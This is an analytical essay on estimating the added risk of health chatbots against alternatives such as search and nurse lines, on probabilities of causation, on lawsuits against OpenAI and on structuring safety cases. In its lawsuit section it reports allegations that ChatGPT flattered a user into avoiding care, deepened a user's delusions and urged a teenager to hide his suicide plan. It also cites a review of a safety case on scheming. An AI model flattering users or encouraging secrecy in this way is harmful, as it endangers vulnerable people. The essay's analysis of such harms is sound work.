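New use of a chatbot raises the total number of times people seek advice. If the chatbot only replaced other sources, each chatbot consultation would come with roughly one fewer search, call or conversation elsewhere. Many of the questions are new if chatbot consultations grow much faster than use of other sources falls. If visits to doctors fall while searches and calls to nurses hold steady, the chatbot may be keeping people from care.

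### Chatbots used alongside other sources

Suppose a search engine wrongly reassures 10% of people who need hospital care, a chatbot also wrongly reassures 10%, and the two make their mistakes independently. If people who consult both stay at home only when both reassure them, 1% wrongly stay at home. If they stay at home when either one reassures them, 19% do. A trial that gave each person only one of the two sources would find no difference between them, and could not show whether using both helps or harms.

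People often combine chatbots with search engines. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, recorded the browsing of 308 Americans and found that most sessions involving a chatbot also involved a search engine. Chatbot users visited an average of 20.8 different sites in these mixed sessions, and about 6 in sessions with a chatbot but no search engine. However, a session ended only after 30 minutes of inactivity, and a typical session with searching lasted nearly two hours, so someone who asked ChatGPT about a rash and later googled a restaurant in the same session would have counted as using both.

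People may also combine a chatbot with other sources less often as they get used to it. Gholami and colleagues found that searching rose briefly after people adopted a chatbot, while Shi and colleagues found a brief rise followed by the 39% fall described earlier. Shi and colleagues conclude that AI may both replace and complement search, depending on the household and how much time has passed. UCLA Anderson Review describes research that found a similar delay of about 20 weeks, which the researchers interpret as the time people needed to learn which questions a chatbot handled well and to stop double-checking its answers. After that, searches containing words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply, but people kept using search engines to find particular websites.

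A month-long trial could measure the chatbot while people are still checking its answers. If checking catches half of the harmful errors, the harm from those errors will double once people stop, even if the model stays the same.

When patients use a chatbot as well as seeing a doctor, it can change what happens in the consultation. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, patients saw doctors with or without the chatbot, so it replaced no source of care, but prescribing fell and testing rose. Patients offered the chatbot said they were less likely to follow the doctor's advice. Doctors also reported lower compliance, though they found these patients easier to communicate with and clearer about their symptoms. The survey estimates are imprecise, but the changes in treatment alone show that a chatbot can alter patients' care even when it doesn't replace their doctor. In the following months,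 the effect on prescribing faded, but patients who had been offered the chatbot remained 1.6 percentage points more likely to have tests.

A developer can check whether people combine AI advice with other sources by asking users what else they consulted about the same problem, and by asking nurses and doctors how often patients mention a chatbot. A trial can account for this combined use by letting participants in the AI arm keep their usual sources, and by following participants long enough for their habits to settle.

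### Sources that exist but are hard to use

A free nurse line is no alternative for someone who has never heard of it. Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), set out conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards to match those of an equally capable competitor without increasing misuse:

| Condition | What it requires | How likely they think it is to hold |
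|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Bad actors know about the competitor's risky model | Questionable |
| Low switching costs | They can easily move to it | Questionable |
| No complementarities | Using both models gives them no extra benefit | Unlikely |

Williams and colleagues wrote these conditions for people seeking dangerous help, but they are also useful for advice. It is probably even less safe to assume that people seeking advice know their alternatives and can switch easily, since a person with a worrying symptom will rarely compare every source that might help. The last condition fails whenever people combine sources in a way that changes their decisions.

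Cost, delay and embarrassment stop people from using available sources of advice. In West Health's survey, 27% of recent users turned to AI partly because they didn't want to pay for a visit, 21% because they had no time to make an appointment, 21% because a provider had dismissed or ignored them, and 18% because they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of US adults, or about half of chatbot health users, ask chatbots about health topics they are uncomfortable discussing. In Britain, Health Tech World's *'Highly concerning' poll reveals one in seven preferring AI* (2026) reports that 15% of more than 2,000 respondents had turned to chatbots for health advice, a quarter of them because of long National Health Service waiting lists.

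These obstacles differ greatly between groups. In the KFF poll, 38% of AI health users under 30 said a major reason for using AI was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. A family doctor is therefore a much more realistic comparison for a 60-year-old than for a 22-year-old. Surveys should ask whether people have ever used the alternative they name, because many will name the one they think they ought to use.

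People also ask more questions when advice is easier to get. Williams and colleagues warn that accidental harm tends to grow with exposure, and can grow even while the harm per consultation falls. Suppose a chatbot replaces 1,000 searches and reduces harmful outcomes from 14 to 12. The same people also ask it 3,000 questions about minor matters they would otherwise have safely ignored, and 1 in 1,000 of the answers leads to harm, perhaps by suggesting a supplement that interacts with a medicine. Those answers add 3 harmful outcomes, which brings the total to 15.

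| | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmful outcomes | 14 | 15 |
| Harmful outcomes per 1,000 consultations | 14 | 3.75 |

The rate of harm per consultation falls by almost three-quarters, but one more person comes to harm. A developer can avoid mistaking the lower rate for less harm overall by measuring harm per person per year, in a trial that compares people with and without access to the chatbot.

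### One error shared by many users

Suppose that 100,000 people each ask one question, and each has a 1% chance of getting an answer that leads to harm. If the errors are independent, as they might be if everyone asked a different friend, the expected number of people harmed is 1,000, with a standard deviation of

√(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 31.

The actual number will almost always be between 900 and 1,100.

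Now suppose that all 100,000 ask the same chatbot, which has a 1% chance of an error that affects every one of them. The expected number harmed is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is

100,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 9,950.

There is a 99% chance that nobody is harmed and a 1% chance that everybody is.

Real systems fall between these extremes. If the errors of any two of the N users have a correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent errors. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 31 to about 995.

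Marginal risk, calculated as a difference in average harm, is zero in this example. The greater spread matters if 100,000 harmful outcomes at once are worse than 1,000 on each of a hundred occasions, as they would be if they overwhelmed hospitals or exhausted the supply of a medicine. On the other hand, a developer who discovers a shared error can correct it for everyone, which nobody can do for the mistaken beliefs of 1,000 separate friends.

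There is some evidence that AI gives people more uniform advice. Aral and colleagues, for example, found a narrower range of information in AI search answers. The hospital chatbot's warnings about medicines also leaned in one direction, which Chen and colleagues attribute to AI developers' efforts to avoid legal liability. The hospital's doctors differed in how readily they prescribed, so patients who relied on them alone would have heard a wider range of views.

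Uniform advice is not necessarily wrong, and search engines also spread shared errors when thousands of people read the same top result. A fair comparison would estimate how strongly errors are correlated under each source. Treating searchers' errors as independent would exaggerate the difference between a chatbot and a search engine.

To find shared errors, researchers can present each case in many wordings and check whether the mistakes cluster. They did in the earlier test of ChatGPT Health, where most of the missed emergencies came from a single asthma case. Even a large trial can miss shared errors, because its confidence interval applies only to the version and questions tested. An update or a newly approved drug could later introduce an error that reaches every user who asks about the affected topic. A developer should therefore estimate how many people one plausible shared error could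 harm before anyone noticed, and report that figure along with the average.

### What a human adviser does besides answering

Two sources can give identical advice but lead to different amounts of harm. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people who ask about symptoms need an ambulance at once, and that a nurse and a chatbot both tell all 20 to call one, but three hesitate. The nurse hears that they are afraid and stays on the line until the ambulance service takes over, while the chatbot does nothing after its reply. If the delay harms all three chatbot users, the chatbot adds 3 harmful outcomes per 1,000, which is half the gap between the chatbot and the nurse line in the invented example.

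Asking questions in conversation is a safeguard too. In an example from Hua and colleagues, someone told ChatGPT-5.5 only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. The reply began with self-care advice, continued with a long list of emergency signs, and ended with questions, including whether the person had slurred speech. Hua and colleagues consider the questions the right next step but point out that a dizzy person may struggle to find them at the end of a long reply. A nurse on the telephone would probably have noticed slurred speech without asking.

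The person typing may not be the patient. In the Copilot data, one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else, such as a child, parent or partner. Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that information given on another person's behalf may be less accurate or complete. A nurse can ask to speak to the patient, and a doctor can examine them.

A professional can also refuse a request or insist on supervising what follows. Tanatarova reports that the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI and its chief executive in October 2026. The woman had died after tapering off her medication, and the family alleges that the AI gave dangerous and inaccurate advice. Whether or not the allegations are true, any comparison between a chatbot and the prescribing doctor should cover the doctor's ability to monitor a change in dose as well as the accuracy of their advice. It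 should also establish how many patients would have consulted the doctor at all.

A human adviser can notice distress, which protects some people, but others avoid human advisers because they fear embarrassment in front of another person. When these users turn to a chatbot, they lose a safeguard they would not have used anyway.

Researchers can detect lost safeguards by grading the advice and measuring the outcomes separately. If doctors who don't know the source rate advice from a chatbot and a nurse equally, but similar people come to more harm after using the chatbot, something other than the advice is probably responsible. Records of how often nurses transfer calls, ring people back or decline to advise could help researchers identify which safeguards were lost.

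### Sources that decline as people leave them

The rates in the original example depend on each alternative staying the same however many people leave it. Suppose a nurse line takes 200,000 calls a year. A chatbot draws away 120,000 of them, and the health service closes the line because too few people use it. The other 80,000 callers now use a search engine, and their rate of harm rises from 6 per 1,000 to 14. That is 640 more harmful outcomes a year among people who don't use the AI, so a trial of its users would not include them.

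The closure also makes the chatbot look better. While the nurse line was open, the chatbot added 6 harmful outcomes per 1,000 among people who would otherwise have called the nurse line. Once the line has closed, those people would otherwise use a search engine, and the chatbot appears to prevent 2 harmful outcomes per 1,000. The correct baseline is the world without the AI, in which the nurse line would still be open. The earlier suggestion to keep everything except AI current in a pre-AI baseline applies only to closures that would have happened anyway, because a closure that the AI caused is part of its effect.

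Websites could decline in a similar way. Shi and colleagues found that over ten months, 74% of households using ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to an outside website, compared with 10% for Google. Websites that depend on advertising also received a smaller share of visits from ChatGPT than of visits from Google. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes publishers' argument that Google's AI summaries satisfy readers without sending them to the source pages. Aral and colleagues warn that losing traffic could greatly weaken the incentive to produce new information. Gholami and colleagues cite earlier research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, declined after ChatGPT's release.

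But people do not seem to have abandoned the web in general. Gholami and colleagues found that people visited more distinct websites after adopting a chatbot, and that this increase lasted. None of this research measured whether health information became worse. The danger is probably greatest for sources that depend on advertising or volunteers, and smaller for publicly funded health services.

Chen and colleagues looked directly for effects on non-users. They compared two groups of patients without the chatbot, those whose doctors also saw patients with it and those whose doctors did not, and found no difference in treatment. However, the experiment lasted a month and few patients used the chatbot, so it could not have shown what happens when most patients have used one for years.

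The early signs that another source of advice is declining are falling call volumes, shorter opening hours and pages that nobody updates. A developer who repeats the same trial every year can also check whether the control group, using a search engine, does worse each year on the same written cases. If it does, either the search engine has deteriorated or people have become worse at using it, and the developer should find out whether AI is the reason before claiming credit for AI's growing advantage over search.

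### Where other help is scarce

The same failures can mean that a chatbot prevents more harm than a comparison with search suggests. Suppose the invented chatbot is used in a rural area without a nurse line, where 10% of its users would have gone straight to care, 60% would have had no help and 30% would have searched. The baseline is

0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 14 = 16.4

harmful outcomes per 1,000. The chatbot prevents 4.4 of them, more than twice the 2 that a comparison with a search engine would show.

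In this area, AI advice mostly helps people who would otherwise have asked nobody, because they would usually have stayed at home. A chatbot that costs little and answers at night removes obstacles that kept them from getting advice, and few of them lose the safeguards of a human adviser.

OpenAI describes a case in which a woman in Indonesia suddenly lost vision and her family attributed it to fatigue. Her daughter in San Francisco described the symptoms to ChatGPT, which warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure, went to hospital and later recovered most of her sight in the affected eye. The relevant baseline in this case was the family's mistaken explanation. Because OpenAI selected the case, it doesn't show how often such things happen.

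There is little broader evidence of this benefit. In West Health's survey, 22% of recent users said AI had helped them identify health problems earlier, but nobody checked whether it had. OpenAI counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from US "hospital deserts", places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital. The count shows that people there use ChatGPT, but not what they would have done without it. The chatbot's own rate of harm may also be higher there, because advice to go to hospital prevents little harm if people can't get there in time.

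A developer that wants credit for reaching people with no other help needs to measure outcomes where those people live, using a control group that has only the help available there. The developer can't also claim that the chatbot merely replaces search for the same people.

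## Deciding whether the advice caused one person's decision

Among people who would otherwise have used a search engine, the invented chatbot prevents 2 harmful outcomes per 1,000. Suppose one of these people is the woman with the tight chest, who followed the chatbot's advice, stayed at home and now has a damaged heart. The developer can't answer her by citing that average.

Of every 1,000 people like her, 12 come to harm with the chatbot, and 14 would have come to harm with a search engine. The net reduction of two can hide opposing effects. The chatbot may have prevented two injuries and caused none, or it may have prevented all 14 injuries that searching would have led to and caused all 12 that occurred, including hers.

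### The probability of necessity

What she wants to know is the probability of necessity, which Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define as the probability that an event would not have happened without a given cause, when both in fact occurred. For advice, it is the chance that a person who got the advice and was harmed would have escaped harm without it. If H_b is 1 when the person would have come to harm under baseline b and 0 otherwise, then

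PN = P(H_b = 0 | the person used the AI and came to harm).

The average effect concerns everyone who asks the chatbot. PN concerns only the 12 in 1,000 who were harmed.

No trial can measure PN directly, but a trial can limit it. Let p₁ be the rate of harm with the AI and p₀ the rate under the baseline, both from a randomized trial. Tian and Pearl show that

max(0, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁),

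and that nobody can tighten these limits without further data or assumptions.

Of every 1,000 people, 12 are harmed with the chatbot and 6 with the nurse line. At most 6 of the 12 would also have been harmed with the nurse line, so at least 6 would have escaped harm, and the lower limit of PN is 0.5. The upper limit is 1 because 994 people per 1,000 would have been safe with the nurse line, and all 12 could be among them. The upper limit falls below 1 only when harm is common. If 80% of people were harmed with an AI and 50% without it, at most 50 of every 80 people harmed would have been safe without it, so PN could not exceed 0.63.

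| What the person would have done without the chatbot | Harm per 1,000 without it | Lowest possible PN | Highest possible PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone straight to care | 2 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Called the nurse line | 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Used a search engine | 14 | 0 | 1 |

The table assumes that the chatbot's rate of 12 per 1,000 holds within each group, which a developer would have to check.

In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often taken this to require that the exposure more than double the rate of harm. If the rate more than doubles, PN must be above 0.5. A claim by someone who would have gone straight to care easily meets this standard, because the chatbot multiplies that group's rate of harm by six. A claim by someone who would have called the nurse line just misses it, because that group's rate exactly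 doubles.

The searcher's PN could be anything from 0 to 1, so the trial provides no evidence about her case either way. Missing the standard therefore does not show that the advice was probably harmless, which is why Tian and Pearl call the doubling rule conservative.

### Assuming that advice never prevents harm

Epidemiologists often report a single figure for the share of cases that an exposure caused. To get it from a trial, they must assume that the exposure never protects anyone. PN then equals its lower limit, so it would be exactly 0.83 for people who would have gone straight to care and 0.5 for those who would have called a nurse. A court would have one number instead of a range. The assumption also favours the developer, because it rules out every value above the minimum.

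The "no prevention" assumption is implausible for advice, though it may be reasonable for a poison. A chatbot that tells some people to wait also tells others to go to hospital, including some who would otherwise have stayed at home. For people who would otherwise have searched, the assumption must be false, because their rate of harm is lower with the chatbot, which is possible only if it protected some of them.

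The trial figures for the nurse line are consistent with the assumption, but a small departure from it changes the answer. Suppose the chatbot protects one person per 1,000 whom the nurse line would have failed. Then only 5 people would have been harmed with either source, and the other 7 of the chatbot's 12 were harmed because they used it. PN rises from 0.5 to 0.58. With the overall rates fixed, each additional person the chatbot protects means that one more of its injured users was harmed because they used it, so a developer who argues that the product saves lives strengthens the injured users' case in this respect.

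### Narrowing the range

More information about the person can narrow the limits. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives tighter ones from characteristics that researchers measured in their studies. The earlier mix of users illustrates the gain: 30% would have gone straight to care, 20% would have had no help, 35% would have searched and 15% would have called a nurse. Their overall baseline was 10.4 per 1,000, so a trial that lumped them together would give a lower limit of (12 − 10.4)/12, or 0.13. Working out the limit for each group and averaging by share gives

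0.3 × 0.83 + 0.15 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33.

The limit rises because the people the chatbot protects in two of the groups no longer offset those it harms in the other two.

Data on people who chose for themselves can help even more. Tian and Pearl give an invented example in which a man dies after choosing to take a drug, and his family sues the manufacturer. In a randomized experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it, so PN is at least 0.125. Outside the experiment, half of all patients chose the drug and half avoided it. Of every 1,000 patients in each group, 2 died among those who chose it and 28 among those who avoided it.

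The deaths among those who avoided the drug come to 14 per 1,000 of all patients. The death rate in the experiment when nobody took the drug was the same, so those who avoided the drug account for all of these deaths, and everyone who would have chosen it would have survived without it. PN is therefore 1, apart from sampling error, and the drug killed the man, even though the experiment showed only a slight average effect.

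Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they made up the numbers, and real ones would rarely be so decisive. But people who sue over a chatbot's advice chose to consult it, whereas trial participants used it because researchers told them to. The two groups may differ in ways that matter, as the patients did. Comparing trial results with records of what happens to people who choose for themselves might therefore reveal more about a plaintiff than a larger trial would.

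Even excellent data usually give only a range for the probability that the advice caused the decision. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes this point about litigation and adds that the limits of the range are subject to statistical error. Researchers are still trying to narrow the range. Most recently, *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so using partial knowledge of how the variables affect each other.

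*New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Murtas, Dawid and Musio, 2017) uses data on a step between the exposure and the outcome. For advice, the obvious step is the decision the person then makes. If the woman had called an ambulance at once despite what the chatbot told her, its advice could not have harmed her by delaying the call.

Separating the steps also shows that her escaping harm can be less likely than not even when each step is more likely than not. Without the chatbot, she would have escaped harm only if she had sought care earlier and the treatment had prevented the damage. If there is a 70% chance that she would have sought care, and a 60% chance that treatment would then have prevented the damage, the chance that she would have escaped harm is only 42%.

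### But-for causation and the choice of what to remove

Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's conduct (the but-for test). The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that it would not have.

The test also needs a baseline, and the legal one may differ from the developer's. In a negligence case, the usual comparison is with what would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care, not if the defendant had never existed. If the fault was that the chatbot told a woman with signs of a heart attack to wait until morning, the comparison is with what she would have done if it had told her to call an ambulance, not with how she would have fared using a search engine.

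The reply that "people would only have looked it up anyway" is stronger when the complaint is that the chatbot should not have answered at all, because if it had refused, the woman would have had to go somewhere else. When the complaint is that the answer was bad, the comparison is with a careful answer. A developer could therefore prove that a chatbot adds no risk compared with search and still lose a lawsuit over one bad answer.

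### Several sources that would each have been enough

The but-for test fails when more than one cause would have been enough on its own. Suppose the woman asked the chatbot and also woke her husband, both said it was a muscle, and either one's reassurance alone would have kept her at home. If she had asked only one of them, she would still have stayed. By the but-for test, neither caused her to stay, which seems absurd.

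Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, none of which protects him. Exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can truthfully argue that he would have become ill even if it had taken precautions, because the other four mines would still have exposed him. The marginal risk from each mine is zero, although together they make the disease certain. Williams and colleagues say that courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable anyway, under doctrines that drop the but-for test when several parties contribute to a harm.

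In such cases, many American courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. California's standard jury instruction describes this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause. Under this test, the chatbot and the husband could both have caused the woman to stay at home.

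The substantial-factor test is vaguer than the but-for test because no numerical threshold defines a substantial contribution. It can also still require a counterfactual. California's jury instruction can include the rule that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Courts omit that rule when independent causes operated together and each would have been enough to cause the harm.

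That exception covers only causes that actually operated. If the husband slept through the night, the chatbot was the only source that reassured her, even if he would have given the same bad advice had she woken him. The developer could still argue that she would have stayed at home anyway. That argument might succeed with good evidence of what the husband would have said, but such evidence is bound to be weak because he was asleep.

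The asbestos analogy only partly fits advice. Fibres from different mines harm the lungs in the same way, but one source of advice can contradict or correct another. The husband's agreement with the chatbot may also carry less weight than it appears to if he was only repeating what it had told his wife.

Williams and colleagues mention another legal danger for a company that weakens its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. The company acknowledged the risk when it introduced the safeguards, so it would find it hard to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable.

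### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Several lawsuits raise these questions. The accounts below come from the parties' allegations and arguments, not from court findings.

| Lawsuit | Where | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| A former pastor's suit over medical advice | California state court | Filed July 22, 2026 |
| Families' suits over suicide | California state court | Still before the court on December 1, 2026 |
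| Private suits over a university shooting | Florida federal court | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three of them |
| Florida attorney general's suit | Florida state court | Request for a temporary injunction, September 28, 2026 |

**Medical advice.** Scott Winters, the former pastor from Florida whose pulmonary embolism was mentioned earlier, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment and practised medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). The complaint also alleges that Winters asked about dizziness and unstable blood pressure for months, and that the chatbot told him to rest at home in a recliner (Quartz, 2026). It allegedly said that his condition would merit professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes.

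OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never be a substitute for medical care. In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), its spokesman also noted that people commonly search the internet. That comes close to the substitution assumption, which may be true of most users, but causation in this case depends on what Winters would have done without the advice.

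**Suicide.** KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who blame ChatGPT for relatives' deaths and are pursuing their claims in San Francisco. One suit, which concerns a 15-year-old boy from Lebanon, is among three announced in October by Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs against technology companies.

Causation is especially hard to establish here because many of the people were already in distress. A surviving user with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot drove him deeper into existing delusions (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). His illness makes it harder to say what would have happened without the chatbot, but it does not rule out the chatbot as a cause, since both may have been necessary. In suicide cases, a family could prove but-for causation and still lose, because courts traditionally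 regarded suicide as a choice that relieved earlier wrongdoers of responsibility, though they now recognize exceptions.

In 2025, a student at Florida State University killed two people and injured six. The Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges in a complaint filed on June 1 that the student had discussed mass shootings with ChatGPT, and that it answered a practical question from him minutes before the attack. The complaint uses but-for language to link the shooting to the earlier suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, alleging that Raine and others might have lived if not for ChatGPT.

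OpenAI's defence in the private suits goes beyond causation. The company argues that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). One victim's widow replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If a judge accepts OpenAI's arguments about duty or products, the suits could end before anyone decides whether the chatbot made a difference.

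The state's own suit rests on consumer protection law and public nuisance. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The attorney general then asked a judge to halt the development of new models until OpenAI adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). On October 14, eight more state attorneys general announced their own suits (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

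In its complaint, Florida also cites the British trial of health chatbots by Bean and colleagues, and says that people using AI get a wrong diagnosis as often as people who try to diagnose themselves. This is odd evidence that AI caused harm, because equal error rates would mean that the AI added no errors on average. It makes more sense as evidence of deception. If OpenAI's advertising led people to expect more accurate diagnoses than their own guesses, the relevant baseline is what the company promised.

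### Evidence about one person

Population data give a range, and evidence about the individual can shift it. Suppose the woman's first message to the chatbot said that she was about to leave for the hospital. Among injured users, 30% would have gone straight to care. If 40% of them mention such a plan in their first message, and only 5% of the other injured users do, the chance that she would have gone is

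(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.77.

The lower limit on her PN rises from 0.33 to about 0.67, so the advice probably did cause her injury. This assumes that within each group, people who mention a plan face the same risks as those who don't. Such percentages are rarely available in real cases, but the same reasoning applies. Evidence is useful to the extent that it is more likely if the person would have acted differently without the advice.

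A complete transcript shows what the chatbot told the person, which is far better evidence than anyone has about a conversation with a husband. It can also show that the user changed their mind, for example by dropping a plan to see a doctor after the chatbot's reply. Selected quotations are much weaker evidence. The father of the Lebanese boy told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count shows that the theme was prominent, but not whether the boy or the chatbot introduced it, or whether it changed what he did.

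Experts could also send the same messages to the same model many times to see how often it gives the dangerous answer. This would help show whether the answer was rare or a predictable fault, but not whether the user relied on it. The test also requires the version of the model that the user had. In a suit over a teenager's overdose, OpenAI pointed out that the version involved is no longer available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. The company may still have a copy.

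**Timing.** Timing can rule out advice that came after the decision, but it is much weaker evidence that earlier advice caused it. A CBS News report on a mother's lawsuit is titled *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. A person in crisis may turn to a chatbot because of the crisis, so the conversation and the suicide could be close together even if the conversation had no influence. Similarly, a gunman who asked a chatbot a question minutes before an attack had probably already decided to attack, so any influence on that decision would have to come from earlier conversations.

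What people planned before they consulted the chatbot is probably the best evidence of what they would have done without it. Text messages to friends and past behaviour are both good evidence. If the woman called an ambulance the last time her chest felt tight, she would probably have called one again. In a suicide case, earlier attempts or plans suggest that the danger existed before the person used the chatbot, but they do not show that the death was inevitable. The Florida complaint alleges that Adam Raine wrote that he wanted someone to find out and try to stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him to keep his plan hidden. If so, the chatbot may have removed a chance of rescue even though it did not create the intention.

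Winters allegedly told ChatGPT that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, and ChatGPT allegedly replied that most people "simply don't understand" (NeuronFeed). This suggests that without ChatGPT he would have heard only good advice, so a search engine seems the wrong comparison. But he stayed at home despite that good advice, so he may have been reluctant to go whatever anyone told him. Messages from before he started asking about his symptoms might show whether he was already reluctant.

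A doctor who treated Winters allegedly said that the immobility from resting in the recliner had caused the embolism (FindLaw). The counterfactual for that harm is whether he would have moved around more without the advice, which is a separate question from whether he would have gone to hospital sooner. If he had used a search engine instead, he might have been just as slow to seek care but never seen a suggestion to rest for weeks.

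**What the user says afterwards.** Winters says he had serious symptoms for six weeks and that ChatGPT wrongly attributed them to something else (Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*). He is well placed to report what he felt and read. His view of what he would otherwise have done is less reliable, because he now knows the symptoms were dangerous and his lawsuit depends on the answer. What patients tell a nurse on arrival deserves more weight, because they don't yet know the diagnosis and haven't thought of suing. When the user has died, relatives have to reconstruct what the person intended, often from the disputed transcripts.

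## Writing and checking a claim of low added risk

A claim of low added risk can be checked only if it rules out some possible results. Suppose the developer of the invented health chatbot tells a regulator, "Our assistant adds little risk beyond a web search." Nobody could prove this wrong. If a trial found two extra harmful outcomes per 1,000 consultations, the developer could reply that two still counts as "little." If people who used to call a nurse came to more harm with the chatbot, the developer could reply that the comparison was with web search.

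### Rewriting the claim

The developer might write instead:

> From January to March 2027, about 40,000 adults in Britain will consult version 4.1 of the assistant 100,000 times a month about their own new symptoms, and then decide whether and when to get care. Within 30 days, those decisions will lead to at most 1 more case of serious harm per 1,000 consultations than if the same people had no AI advice but had the other help available in October 2026. We are 95% confident of this.

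The biggest change is the baseline. Using "a web search" meant assuming that everyone would have searched, while the new baseline is whatever these people would have done without AI advice, which includes the AI answers in search engines. A developer who also wants to compare the chatbot with rival chatbots should write a second claim with its own limit.

"Little" now means 1 per 1,000, or 100 people a month. The developer also states the number of consultations, because total harm can grow with use even if the rate stays fixed. Company policies are often vaguer. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2025 policy referred to a "small" increase in risk and OpenAI's to one that is not "meaningful". They add that a company would have to establish what such a word means before relying on it.

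*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a trial safety case with a similarly specific top claim, that a company's coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The claim is about absolute risk, so it needs no baseline. It also covers any updates during the three months, whereas the health developer's claim covers only version 4.1. Extending the developer's claim to later versions would require a test that each update must pass before release.

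### Laying out the argument

Many safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* defines a claim as a true-or-false statement and an argument as the rule that connects the claim to the evidence. Some safety cases also list defeaters, findings that would undo a claim.

The main argument here is a subtraction. If the chatbot leads to 12 harmful outcomes per 1,000 consultations and the alternatives would have led to 14.2, the difference is −2.2, well below the limit of 1. The subtraction depends on several supporting claims:

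| Supporting claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, 30% of users would have had no help, 50% would have searched and 20% would have called the nurse line | Answers from a random sample of users before their first consultation | More than 26% would have gone straight to care |
| These alternatives lead to 14.2 harmful outcomes per 1,000 | A trial's control group, checked against nurse-line records | A true rate below 11 |
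| The chatbot leads to 12 per 1,000 | The trial's AI group, followed through hospital and death records | A true rate above 15.2 |
| No single error is likely to harm many users at once | Tests of each case in many wordings | A type of emergency that the chatbot usually misses |
| The chatbot does not weaken other sources of help | Nurse-line call volumes and opening hours | Cuts to the nurse line because callers left for the chatbot |
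| Users get the version that the trial tested | Release logs | A change to the model, its instructions or its filters |

Each numerical defeater assumes that the other figures are correct. Several smaller errors could together defeat the top claim, so the developer also needs a confidence interval for the difference itself.

The first row is the weakest, because the developer's survey had no answer option for people who would have gone straight to care. If a better survey finds the mix from the earlier example, where these people make up 30% of users, the baseline falls to 10.4, the difference becomes +1.6, and the top claim fails even if every other row is sound.

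*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model is incapable of secretly working against its developers, has a useful rule for such gaps. Any remaining defeater, or reason the argument might fail, should be a residual doubt whose risk someone has assessed, communicated and accepted. If a defeater is unmitigated, the residual risk is unacceptable. Under this rule, the developer would have to run the better survey before going ahead, rather than just mention the flawed one in a footnote.

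### How the answer changes with the baseline

With 100,000 consultations a month, the chatbot leads to 1,200 harmful outcomes. The table uses the invented rates from earlier examples to compare this total with what would have happened under different baselines.

| What users would otherwise have done | Harmful outcomes a month without the chatbot | Change with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| All had no help | 2,000 | −800 |
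| All used a search engine without AI answers | 1,400 | −200 |
| All used a search engine with AI answers | 1,100 | +100 |
| All asked a rival chatbot | 1,000 | +200 |
| All called the nurse line | 600 | +600 |
| All gone straight to care | 200 | +1,000 |
| Rural mix: 10% straight to care, 60% no help, 30% search | 1,640 | −440 |
| First mix: 30% no help, 50% search, 20% nurse line | 1,420 | −220 |
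| Second mix: 30% straight to care, 20% no help, 35% search, 15% nurse line | 1,040 | +160 |

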